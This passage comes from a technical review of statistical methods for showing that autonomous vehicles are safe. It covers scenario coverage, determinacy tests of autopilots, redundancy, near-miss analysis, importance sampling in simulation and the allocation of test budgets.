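Testing every type of situation gives information about how often the car fails in each type, but not about how often each type occurs. Suppose that a team runs 100 tests on each of 100 types, and that the car fails ten times, always in the same type. Coverage of the catalogue is 100%, and the car fails about 10% of the time in that type. With the same test results, the car will fail in about 1 in 1,000 real situations if that type makes up 1% of them, but in about 1 in 10 million if it makes up one in a million.

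If testers choose mostly hard cut-ins, they will overestimate the second factor, the share of cut-ins that the car fails, unless they reweight the results by how often each kind of cut-in occurs in ordinary traffic.

Zhao and colleagues also ask which kind of testing makes a vehicle safer when developers repair the faults it reveals. They adapt a model from software engineering in which the system has a single fault and a repair removes it completely. If the fault causes a failure in a share *q* of real situations, the expected failure probability after testing *t* situations drawn from the operational profile is *q*(1 − *q*)^*t*. Scenario-based testing does better if its tests are more likely than real situations to trigger the fault.

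Suppose there are 100 scenario types and enough money for 10,000 tests. A fault affects one type and causes a failure in 1% of its cases. Scenario-based testing runs 100 tests of each type, while random testing samples each type in proportion to how often it occurs in use.

| Share of real use made up by the faulty type | Chance that random testing finds the fault | Chance that scenario-based testing finds it | Expected failures per million situations after random testing | After scenario-based testing |
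|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 10 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 0.05 | 366 |

Scenario-based testing is much better at finding the rare fault, but removing that fault prevents less than one failure per million situations. Random testing is better at finding the common fault, which matters far more. If each type of situation gets the same number of tests, scenario-based testing is better only when the faulty type makes up less than 1% of real use, the share it would have if all 100 types were equally common. Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that neither approach is always better. Their model is deliberately simple, whereas real vehicles have many faults and imperfect repairs.

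Applying the measure to real vehicles is harder. Developers would have to estimate the operational profile, which changes whenever a city builds or digs up a road. They would also need an acceptable failure rate per scenario, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether human crash statistics can provide one.

### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who received the Turing Award in 2007, has a more basic objection to coverage. Nobody can test every speed and distance, so testers have to draw conclusions about untested cases from the ones the software passes. He and his co-authors argue that doing so is justified only if the driving software has two properties.

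The first, called rationality, is that a car that passes a hard test will also pass easier versions of it. The second, called determinacy, is that a car that completes a manoeuvre safely should also complete it safely when it starts from any point along the way. A determinate car may still choose between several ways of driving, but it has to carry out its choice consistently.

Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots in simulation. Four were modular systems, with separate components for tasks such as planning, and four were end-to-end systems. Each autopilot had to merge, change lanes, and cross junctions with yield signs and with traffic lights. The testers varied the distance to an approaching vehicle and to a stationary one ahead, and worked out when a safe crossing was possible.

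Five of the eight autopilots crashed or broke a safety rule in an easier case after passing a harder one. They included all four end-to-end systems, which failed this way in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the affected types of scenario. LMDrive, one of these four, merged safely in front of a car 35 metres from the merging point. It waited when the testers added a second car behind the first, although the second car should have made no difference.

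None of the eight systems was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. The Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely after starting 11 metres away at 5 metres per second. When the testers restarted it partway through, with every vehicle at the same position and speed as at that point in the first run, it accelerated less and collided. Apollo, developed by the Chinese company Baidu, needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it began braking at that speed than when it had already slowed to it from 30.

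Li and colleagues conclude that testing cannot currently provide strong enough guarantees and that developers should design autopilots to be rational and determinate. They doubt that anyone can ensure rationality by design in end-to-end systems.

In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), Sifakis applied the argument to American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He said the claims had no technical validity, and that simulated miles are meaningful only if the company links them to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. He added that without a coverage criterion there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. By his count, driving involves about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can check these one by one, but they must then check combinations, which is harder because 15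 manoeuvres give 3,375 sequences of three. Sifakis has advised the Chinese ride-hailing company Caocao since June 2026, and its robotaxi project breaks up the task in this way.

### Testing without determinacy

The best reply is that statistical testing needs neither property. If testers draw situations at random from the operational profile, they can estimate the failure rate without using the result in one situation to predict the result in another. An erratic car will fail in some of the sampled situations, and those failures count in the estimate. A car that crashes in one out of ten identical situations has a 10% chance of failure there.

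This answers Sifakis's claim that safety has no scientific basis without a coverage criterion. A long record of real driverless trips can show that serious crashes are rare even if nobody has a complete list of scenarios. This argument does not support the claims about simulated mileage, because simulated situations are a random sample of real ones only if the simulator reproduces real traffic faithfully. It also loses the main advantage of coverage, which was learning about rare failures from a limited number of tests. Without some consistency between similar cases, developers still need to test over the very long distances calculated earlier.

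Some of the inconsistency may also be less serious than it looks. Apollo's extra 26 metres are just under a second of travel at 27.5 metres per second. A car that starts at that speed may lose time before its brakes take full effect, unlike one that is already braking. If that explains the difference, testers could solve the problem by including the state of the brakes in the scenario description. Braking delay would not explain why an autopilot passes a hard test and fails an easier one. The eight autopilots are also openly available systems, so the results may not carry over to commercial robotaxis.

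### A driving test for autonomous vehicles

In October 2026, Henry Liu, co-author of the article on the curse of rarity, and his colleagues proposed combining a catalogue of scenarios with statistical testing (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They argue that systems built on deep learning do not always behave the same way twice, so testers have to measure probabilities as well as check fixed scenarios. The testers would be independent and would examine the car's driving without access to its software.

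*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-part test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test for humans. The second, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the car in simulated traffic and estimates its crash rate.

The trial version of the competency test covered 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk. These skills relate to crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding Michigan county. For cut-ins, the testers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and graded possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out cases where almost no reaction was needed or a crash was unavoidable, and tested the harder remaining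 cases more densely.

The rule for passing is strict:

- The car attempts each case three times, and a collision in any attempt fails the case.
- One failed case means that the car lacks that skill.
- A car that lacks any of the skills fails the whole test.

Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14 skills. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of attempts at the crossing described above. It also failed unprotected left turns, although it collided in fewer than 3% of attempts. The test grades the car's caution separately, but excessive caution does not affect the result.

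A car that passes every case for a skill receives a certificate with a stated confidence level, which was 95% in the trial. Liu and colleagues get this figure by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, the kind of inference Li and colleagues reject. Without that assumption, the attempts justify less confidence, because a car with a 1% chance of crashing in each attempt would still have a 30% chance of passing all 120 attempts in a 40-case test.

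The Driving Intelligence Test does not depend on that assumption, and it has no pass mark. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware.Universe had an estimated three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The test also revealed a fault that a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one position, the car replanned its path and then got stuck, which Autoware's developers have since fixed. The testers gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so neither result includes perception errors.

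Fault is again in question in many of the crashes. In several, Autoware.Universe had right of way in a roundabout and another driver pushed in. Li and colleagues would not count a crash against a car if another driver caused it by breaking the rules, but Liu and colleagues do, because a careful driver would have slowed down. Counting these crashes is better for a comparison with all human crashes, provided that simulated drivers push in as often as real ones do.

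## Ways to learn about rare failures with less driving

The distances calculated earlier, such as 275 million miles without a death, are based only on counting failures, which leaves out a lot of useful information. When a car brakes for no reason or comes within half a second of a collision, that is evidence about its risk even if nobody is hurt. Simulators can also produce dangerous situations far more often than they arise on the road. Such evidence can shorten a road test, but only with extra assumptions, and developers have to show that those assumptions hold.

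### Splitting the risk into factors

Under ISO 21448, developers can turn a limit on harm into a limit on hazardous behaviour by estimating how likely it is that the behaviour occurs where it could cause harm, that nobody averts the harm, and that the harm is severe. In the earlier example of needless braking, this cut the required failure-free test distance from 300 million miles to 1.5 million.

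If any of the three chances is wrong, the limit will be wrong too. For example, if the drivers behind fail to avoid a needlessly braking car 20% of the time instead of 10%, a car that just meets the limit will injure people twice as often as it should. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the calculation also leaves out the uncertainty in each factor. If the 10% comes from only 100 recorded cases, the true chance could be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. Using 16% would lengthen the test to about 2.5 million miles, which is still a large reduction in driving.

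Developers can also split the hazardous behaviour itself into a triggering event and the chance that the car handles it badly. For example, a car can overlook an object in its lane only if there is one. Suppose the limit is one collision of this kind per 100 million miles, and testers meet 100 objects in a million miles of driving. Because of chance, the true frequency could be as high as about 122 per million miles. To stay within the limit, the car may then overlook at most one object in 12,000. Testers could show this with about 45,000 encounters in which the car overlooks nothing. If each of the two estimates has 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95%.

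Meeting 45,000 objects on the road would take about 450 million miles, more than the original test. The split saves driving only if the encounters come from somewhere other than new road driving, such as a test track or old recordings.

Betschinske and colleagues have proposed a version for emergency braking. The software sometimes predicts a collision that would not happen, but it brakes in only some of these cases. If false predictions are much more common than needless braking, testers can estimate the frequency of false predictions with much less driving. They would run the current software on recordings from earlier vehicles to find the chance that a false prediction leads to braking. The result is valid only if the false predictions in those recordings are typical of the new vehicle, and there is no established way to prove this.

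*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) applies similar reasoning to perception. MTBF stands for mean time between failures. Some of the paper's authors work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Perception errors cause collisions only in critical situations, so a car can make many more errors than it has collisions. Using data from German highways, the paper estimates that the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ for a car to average a million hours between collisions. City streets would need a separate calculation because critical situations arise there at a different rate.

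### Redundancy

A car with two separate perception channels overlooks a danger only if both channels miss it. If each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Testing each channel takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, while testing the whole system directly would take 300 million.

Failures with a common cause, such as heavy snow or an error in a shared map, quickly reduce this benefit.

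| Share of each channel's failures that also affect the other | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

If 1% of one channel's failures also occur in the other, two channels are still 100 times as reliable as one, but the developers expected 10,000 times.

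Testing cannot easily show that the share of failures with a common cause is small enough. To establish that it is below one in 10,000, testers would have to examine 30,000 failures of one channel and find none that also affected the other. At one failure per 10,000 hours, collecting that many failures takes 300 million hours, the same time needed to test the whole system. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with multiple versions of a program.

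Mobileye has made redundancy central to its safety case. The argument appears in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which aims for at most one accident due to a sensing error per billion hours. Checking this directly would mean recording a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. The paper instead proposes three sensing subsystems based on different technologies, with the majority deciding whether a situation is dangerous. Each subsystem can miss a real danger or report a "ghost", a danger that does not exist. If the probability of each kind of error is at most *p*, the probability that the majority makes either kind is at most

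6*cp*²

The 6 is three pairs of subsystems times two kinds of error. The factor *c* is how many times more often two subsystems may fail together than if they were independent. If *c* is 1, *p* must be about one in 77,000 to meet the target. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua conclude that each subsystem needs on the order of 100,000 test examples instead of a billion.

The conclusion depends on *c* staying small. If 1% of a subsystem's errors also affect another, *c* is about 775 at this value of *p*, and the bound rises from one in a billion to nearly 800 in a billion. If that share stays at 1% while the subsystems improve, *c* grows further, because coincidental joint failures decline much faster than those with a common cause.

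Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua give physical reasons to expect the subsystems to fail nearly independently. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. These reasons are plausible, but the paper does not measure how often the subsystems fail together. The reasons also don't rule out common causes unrelated to the sensors, such as two neural networks making the same mistake because they were trained on the same wrongly labelled examples.

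Mobileye later built one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that each needs tens of thousands of hours of validation, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensor data first. In its safety methodology, Mobileye multiplies the two subsystems' chances of missing a critical object to get the chance that both miss it, which is correct only if the subsystems' misses are independent. The argument covers only perception, and Mobileye relies on formal rules about safe distances for driving decisions.

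A shorter test is especially useful if developers have to repeat it after every software update. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a paper from Intel, compares 10,000 hours to driving two hours a day for ten years. At that pace, the paper's overall target of 10 million hours would take more than 10,000 years, even if the software were never updated. According to the table above, two channels that each fail once per 10,000 hours would reach this target only if less than about 0.1% of their failures had a common cause.

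Developers do not have to assume complete independence. Betschinske and colleagues describe a statistical model by Berk and colleagues that allows for dependent sensor errors, but fitting it requires data on those errors. Betschinske and colleagues also note that a fully independent second channel for a complex function such as emergency braking is usually too expensive, so the method mostly applies to parts of a system.

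Redundancy can also add protection without lowering the requirements for each channel. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 calculates safety constraints separately from different sensor channels and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates at least two of them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that each channel in such a design must keep its original level of integrity.

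### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so testers can measure their frequency with less driving. They need a way to measure how close two road users came to crashing. A common measure is time to collision, which is the number of seconds until the two would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, and is zero when they crash.

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used for floods, estimates how often a measure reaches levels rarely or never seen in the data. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) describes two ways to apply it to traffic. The block maxima method divides the data into periods and uses the most dangerous event in each. The peaks-over-threshold method uses every event beyond a chosen level, such as a time to collision below one second. For that method, theory suggests a particular curve for the share of events that go beyond the threshold by at least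 *x*:

(1 + *ξx*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. As *ξ* approaches zero, the curve becomes the exponential exp(−*x*/*σ*).

Suppose a car has 1,000 encounters per million miles in which the time to collision falls below one second. If the curve is exponential and each further tenth of a second halves the number of encounters, about one in 1,000 will reach zero. That gives about one collision per million miles. The table shows how this estimate changes with the shape of the curve when the scale stays the same.

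| Shape *ξ* | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | One per 190,000 miles |
| 0 | One per million miles |
| −0.1 | One per 135 million miles |
| −0.15 | None, because the curve ends before it reaches zero seconds |

When the shape is near zero, the typical error in its estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of near misses. With 100 near misses, the error is 0.1, which makes the collision estimate nearly useless. With 1,000, the error is 0.03, which changes the collision estimate by a factor of about two. A million miles of driving could therefore give a rough collision rate, whereas counting collisions over that distance would probably yield none, one or two.

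Estimating collision risk from near misses works only if collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. A car that often brakes late may eventually brake too late, and its near misses are evidence of that risk. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit the person without braking at all, even if it has had few near misses. Near misses would also have given little warning of the Cruise accident, in which the most serious error came after the car had stopped.

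Åsljung and colleagues tested the approach on recordings of ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues report that the resulting collision estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed far less driving than a test that counts failures, but the results depended heavily on how Åsljung's team measured danger. Others have proposed measuring how close an emergency braking system came to braking without cause. This usually requires access to the system's internal data.

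Autonomous vehicles can now supply detailed data for such studies. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues that used sensor data from these vehicles to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Anis and Zhou (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, extended the method to whole road corridors and to near misses with roadside objects. These studies estimate short-term risk at particular places, so a developer would still have to show that the same methods give the long-run crash rate of a particular ADS.

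### Simulation that concentrates on failures

Plain simulation generates traffic situations as often as they occur in reality and counts the failures, so it needs many runs to measure rare ones. Estimating a small probability *p* with a relative error of ε takes about 1/(*p*ε²) runs, according to *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018). If a failure has a probability of one in a million per run, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs.

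Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for the change. Each run's weight is the probability of its situation in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test. Suppose an ideal sampling method makes every kind of failure 10,000 times as common, so one run in 100 fails. In 10,000 runs there will be about 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate with an error of about 10%. Each failure has a weight of 1/10,000, so the weighted total is 0.01. Dividing by the 10,000 runs gives the correct failure rate of one in a million.

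The ideal sampling can't be chosen without knowing in advance where the failures are. O'Kelly and colleagues used a program to search for them. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with five other vehicles whose behaviour came from recordings of human drivers. They counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a small threshold. After each round of simulations, the program shifted the sampling towards situations like the most dangerous ones so far. It learned to sample situations in which other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

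This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, which is useful but far below the factor of 10,000 in the ideal example. Running the simulations in parallel and faster than real time sped up the work further.

### Estimates that are too low

Importance sampling can badly underestimate the probability of failure if the search overlooks one way of failing. Suppose a car's failure probability is one in a million, with 0.6 in a million coming from cut-ins and 0.4 in a million from pedestrians stepping out between parked cars. The program makes dangerous cut-ins common but generates the fatal pedestrian situation only once in 100 million runs. A test of 10,000 runs will almost certainly contain no such situation, and the estimate will be about 0.6 in a million. The calculated margin of error will be small because it reflects only the failures that occurred in the test.

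If the pedestrian does appear, which is unlikely, that one run has a weight of 40 and raises the estimate to about 4,000 in a million. The method is correct on average over all possible tests, but nearly every individual test gives an estimate that is too low. Testers can prevent large overestimates by drawing a tenth of the runs from ordinary traffic, which keeps every weight at ten or below, but this would not help them find the pedestrian.

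The 2018 results show some signs that importance sampling overlooked a type of danger. At one danger threshold, 1.3 million plain runs gave 133 dangerous events per 100,000 runs, while importance sampling with 100,000 runs gave an estimate of 108, with a standard error of about 10. O'Kelly and colleagues also tested a driving system that relied on camera images, and for that system importance sampling gave a lower figure than plain simulation at all four thresholds, including 19 against 43 per 100,000 at one of them. Chance could explain part of the gap, especially as the results at all four thresholds come from the same runs, but an overlooked type of danger would also lower the figures.

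The more random details a simulation has, the greater the risk that a few runs will dominate the estimate, because each run's weight is a product of many ratios. If each of 100 details contributes a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, the weight can be anywhere from 0.00003 to about 14,000. Liu and Feng noted in 2022 that this problem is why most earlier methods worked only for simple scenarios.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tried to solve this problem with dense reinforcement learning, published in *Nature* in 2023. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Here it controls the surrounding traffic and learns to create dangerous situations for the car under test. It learns almost nothing from uneventful moments, so it trains only on critical ones. If the traffic behaves normally the rest of the time, only those critical moments affect a run's weight.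 *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applied the technique to adaptive testing.

Subset simulation, also called splitting, avoids weights by approaching the failure in stages. Testers might first record how often another car comes within ten metres, then continue only those runs to see how often it comes within five, and so on. If there are six stages and a run has a one in ten chance of passing each, the failure has a probability of one in a million. If the stages were independent, about 5,400 runs per stage, or some 32,000 in all, would give an error of 10%. A failure with no gradual approach, such as a sudden loss of steering, would be as hard to find as before.

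### Searching a commercial truck's software for failures

Until recently, researchers had tried these methods mostly on simple driving software. In July 2026, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reported the first test of two of them on a commercial system, a self-driving truck. The team worked with engineers from Torc Robotics. In their simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while a program added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

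| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | None | Not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find likely errors that cause a collision. Diffusion-based sampling uses a model like those that generate images. It repeatedly keeps the most dangerous error patterns and trains the model to produce more of them. Both methods also needed 1,000 training runs before the comparison.

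The 94.6% does not estimate how often the truck crashes. Stress testing tended to repeat one pattern of errors, and its patterns were vastly less likely under the assumed error model than those from diffusion-based sampling. Diffusion-based sampling found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and realistic. Of its nine collisions, four were physically unavoidable by the time the danger appeared, and the other five counted as failures of the truck's planning. Li and colleagues likewise found that making surrounding traffic behave in extreme ways, without regard for what a car can handle, gives highly erroneous results.

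The searches were more useful for diagnosis. Warner and colleagues grouped the stress-testing collisions into three patterns and found that errors in distance along the road mattered more than sideways errors. When they moved the cut-in five metres closer or farther away, the trained program caused a collision in all 200 runs. Engineers can use such results to fix the software. Only the 2,000 plain runs give direct evidence about the failure rate, and by the rule of three they show just that it was below about one in 670 for this manoeuvre and error model.

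Other recent work addresses the estimates themselves. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes error bounds that hold after a fixed number of runs, whereas the usual margins of error are reliable only for large samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adapts importance sampling to AI agents. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the share of all possible scenarios that are dangerous instead of crash probability, so it needs no data on how often each scenario occurs. The paper argues that this measure ranks highly automated vehicles in about the same order as crash probability would, but a ranking cannot show that a vehicle meets a per-mile crash limit.

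### Errors in the simulator

More runs reduce random error but don't correct mistakes in the simulator. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as simulated ones, the simulation will give half the true rate of cut-in collisions, however many miles it covers. If the simulator doesn't model camera glare, failures due to glare will never occur in it, and no weighting of the runs can correct for that.

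Models of other drivers are a particular weakness. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are meaningful only if they can estimate normal traffic behaviour from data. Their recordings showed people driving among other people, so the data contained no information about how people behave around autonomous vehicles.

Developers can avoid simulating the sensors by feeding recorded sensor data to new software. This is common in the industry and can make a new road test unnecessary after a software update. It is less useful after a hardware change, because a sensor's resolution, its position and even the vehicle's vibration can affect what the sensor detects. In 2021 the supplier ZF announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no public details of how it works. The other vehicles in a recording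 also cannot react if the new software drives differently.

Testers can check a simulator against common events, for example by comparing how often the car brakes hard in simulation and on the road. A large difference would reveal a problem. Similar rates would be encouraging but would not prove that the simulator is accurate in the rare situations that cause crashes, where there are few real events to compare.

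### Why road testing is still necessary

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing. They rated each on whether developers can calculate the reduction, how robust the result is, whether the method is ready to use, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They describe the ratings as subjective.

| Approach | Saving can be calculated | Validity | Readiness | Works without inside access |
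|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | Good | Fair to good | Good | Good |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | Good | Fair to good | Fair to good | Poor to good |
| Redundancy | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Accepting less certainty | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Sequential testing | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Bayesian statistics | Good | Poor to good | Poor to good | Good |
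| Routes that provoke more failures | Poor to good | Poor | Poor | Fair to good |
| Extreme value analysis | Good | Poor to good | Fair | Poor to good |
| Reusing recorded drives | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Scenario-based testing | Fair to good | Fair | Fair | Poor to good |

Sequential testing evaluates results as they arrive, and Bayesian statistics can combine them with earlier evidence. Testers can also choose routes that provoke failures, which is importance sampling on real roads. If they drive half their miles in rain but customers will drive only a tenth in rain, each rainy test mile should count as a fifth of a mile. Real routes differ in many other ways, which complicates the weighting, and Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had calculated a valid reduction in test miles from this method. A safer way to reduce test driving is to leave out conditions in which the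 system is certain to be inactive.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that every approach has missing steps or some other substantial shortcoming. Redundancy, sequential testing and splitting the acceptance criterion have no major missing steps, but developers lack guidance and worked examples for them. Developers can also combine methods, for instance by splitting a hazardous behaviour into factors and estimating one of them from recorded drives. Betschinske and colleagues consider research on the events that precede failures especially important because it also helps engineers understand the system.

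None of the ten can fully replace road testing. Even scenario-based testing, which many researchers expect to dominate, needs road data to check that its scenarios cover what happens in traffic. A draft ISO specification for automated driving, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars whose drivers only have to take over when asked should get about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. That amount is practical but much less than the distance formula would require for such cars, so developers would have to make up the difference with other evidence.

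## Dividing a test budget between common and rare failures

A team that can run a million tests has to decide how many to run in ordinary traffic and how many in unusual situations. The best split depends on the purpose of the tests. Engineers looking for faults to repair should test where the next repair is likely to prevent the most harm, while assessors estimating the total remaining risk should test where one more result would most reduce their uncertainty.

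Software engineers call the search for faults debug testing. In operational testing, they draw tests from the operational profile and wait for failures to appear. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor keeps returning to difficult manoeuvres, and operational testing to the driving exam. The driving test that Liu and colleagues propose combines both, using hard cases to reveal missing skills and simulated traffic to obtain a crash rate.

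### Why finding more faults may not make a system safer

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, judged test methods by how often a program would fail after its developers had repaired every fault the tests revealed. In their model, each fault *i* has a failure rate *q*ᵢ, the chance that one use of the program triggers it, and a detection rate *d*ᵢ, the chance that one test does. If every repair works, the expected failure probability after *T* tests is

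Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)^*T*

In operational testing, the two rates are equal. Debug testers try to raise the detection rates by guessing where faults lie, which helps only if they raise the right ones.

Suppose a program has one major fault that causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and 100 minor faults that each cause one in 10 million. Each debug test has a 0.5% chance of triggering any given minor fault, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the major one. After 1,000 debug tests, the testers have repaired about 99 faults, and the program still fails about once per 1,000 uses. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", because the team keeps finding faults without making the program noticeably more reliable. In 1,000 operational tests, the testers find fewer than one fault on average, but they have a 63% chance of finding the major one, and the expected failure rate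 falls to about one in 2,600 uses.

Zhao makes the same point with Adams's example of faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years. Removing 100 of them prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

The better method can also depend on the goal. In another example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has one fault with a failure rate of 1% and five with rates of 0.1%. Testers have six tests to cut the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1%, so they must find either the large fault or all five small ones.

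| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one fault | 97% | 9% |
| Average failure probability after repairs | 1.24% | 1.44% |
| Chance of reaching the 1% target | 4.1% | 5.8% |

The debug testers run one test in each of six areas and have an even chance of hitting each small fault, which takes very good intuition. They still reach the target less often, because only one of their tests could reveal the large fault.

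Debug testing does better when testers have a good idea of where the most important fault is. Frankl and colleagues give an example with 20 faults in which debug testers are good at finding the largest but almost never find the others. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves 2.26 expected failures per 1,000 uses, against 2.50 for operational testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,300 tests, and after 10,000, debug testing leaves 1.9 and operational testing 0.7. A team could therefore start with debug testing and switch to operational testing later, although it would not know exactly when to switch.

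Once a system is very reliable, operational tests almost never fail, so they reveal few faults to fix. Debug testing is then the only realistic way to improve the system further, but it cannot show how reliable the system has become. As a compromise, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) proposes searching for inputs that cause errors in neural networks, while favouring those likely to occur in real use.

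### Dividing tests to estimate the risk

To estimate the overall failure rate, testers can divide driving into strata, which are groups of similar situations. Weighting each stratum's failure rate by its share of real exposure lets them test unusual situations more often than they occur, as in importance sampling. The most precise estimate for a given budget comes from Neyman allocation, named after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. The number of tests in stratum *i* should be proportional to

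*w*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ / √*c*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the stratum's share of exposure, *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of a single test result and *c*ᵢ is the cost of a test. If each test either passes or fails, with failure chance *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or nearly √*p* when failures are rare.

| | Ordinary driving | Unusual situations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exposure | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of failure per situation | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
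| Contribution to failures per million situations | 0.99 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.001 | 0.0316 |
| Share of exposure × standard deviation | 0.00099 | 0.00032 |
| Share of tests at equal cost | 76% | 24% |

Unusual situations carry about ten times the risk of ordinary driving but get only 24% of the tests, because their failures are frequent enough to measure quickly. Ordinary driving needs many tests because its failure rate is hard to measure, and any error in that estimate affects 99% of exposure.

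Estimating the total failure rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 1.4 million tests under this allocation, compared with 1.8 million if the tests are split equally between the two strata and 9.1 million if they are drawn at random from the operational profile. Of the 1.4 million, about 340,000 are in unusual situations and produce about 340 failures. The other 1.1 million are in ordinary driving and produce about one. Roughly a third of such campaigns would produce no failures in ordinary driving, so the estimate of the total can be fairly precise even when the estimate for ordinary driving is not.

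Cost can change the split considerably. If an unusual situation costs 25 times as much to test as a common one, perhaps because it needs a closed track and a crew, it should get only 6% of the tests, though those tests would still take 61% of the money.

The formula follows from adding each test where it would help most. With *n* tests in a stratum, the variance of the overall estimate includes a term *w*²*σ*²/*n*. Adding a test lowers that term by *w*²*σ*²/(*n*(*n* + 1)). If testers keep adding tests wherever this reduction per dollar is largest, *w*²*σ*²/(*c n*²) eventually becomes nearly the same in every stratum, which gives the Neyman formula. Kadane's *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* (2005) shows that choosing tests one at a time in this way gives the best allocation no matter when the money runs out, as long as the results do not influence when testing ends. Kadane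 developed the method for an audit in which the estimated costs could have been wrong by a factor of five.

### Guessing the rates and running a pilot

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure, so testers have to start with a guess. A moderately wrong guess only slightly increases the number of tests needed. If unusual situations actually cause a failure once in 1,000 cases and testers guess once in 4,000, they give those situations 14% of the tests and need 9% more tests in total to get the same precision as with the correct rate. If they guess once in 100,000, the share falls to 3% and they need two and a half times as many tests as with the correct rate.

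A small first round of testing, called a pilot, can catch the larger mistake. A car that fails in one of every 1,000 unusual situations would fail about five times in a pilot of 5,000. The estimated failure rate would usually be within a factor of about three of the true rate, which is accurate enough to plan the main round.

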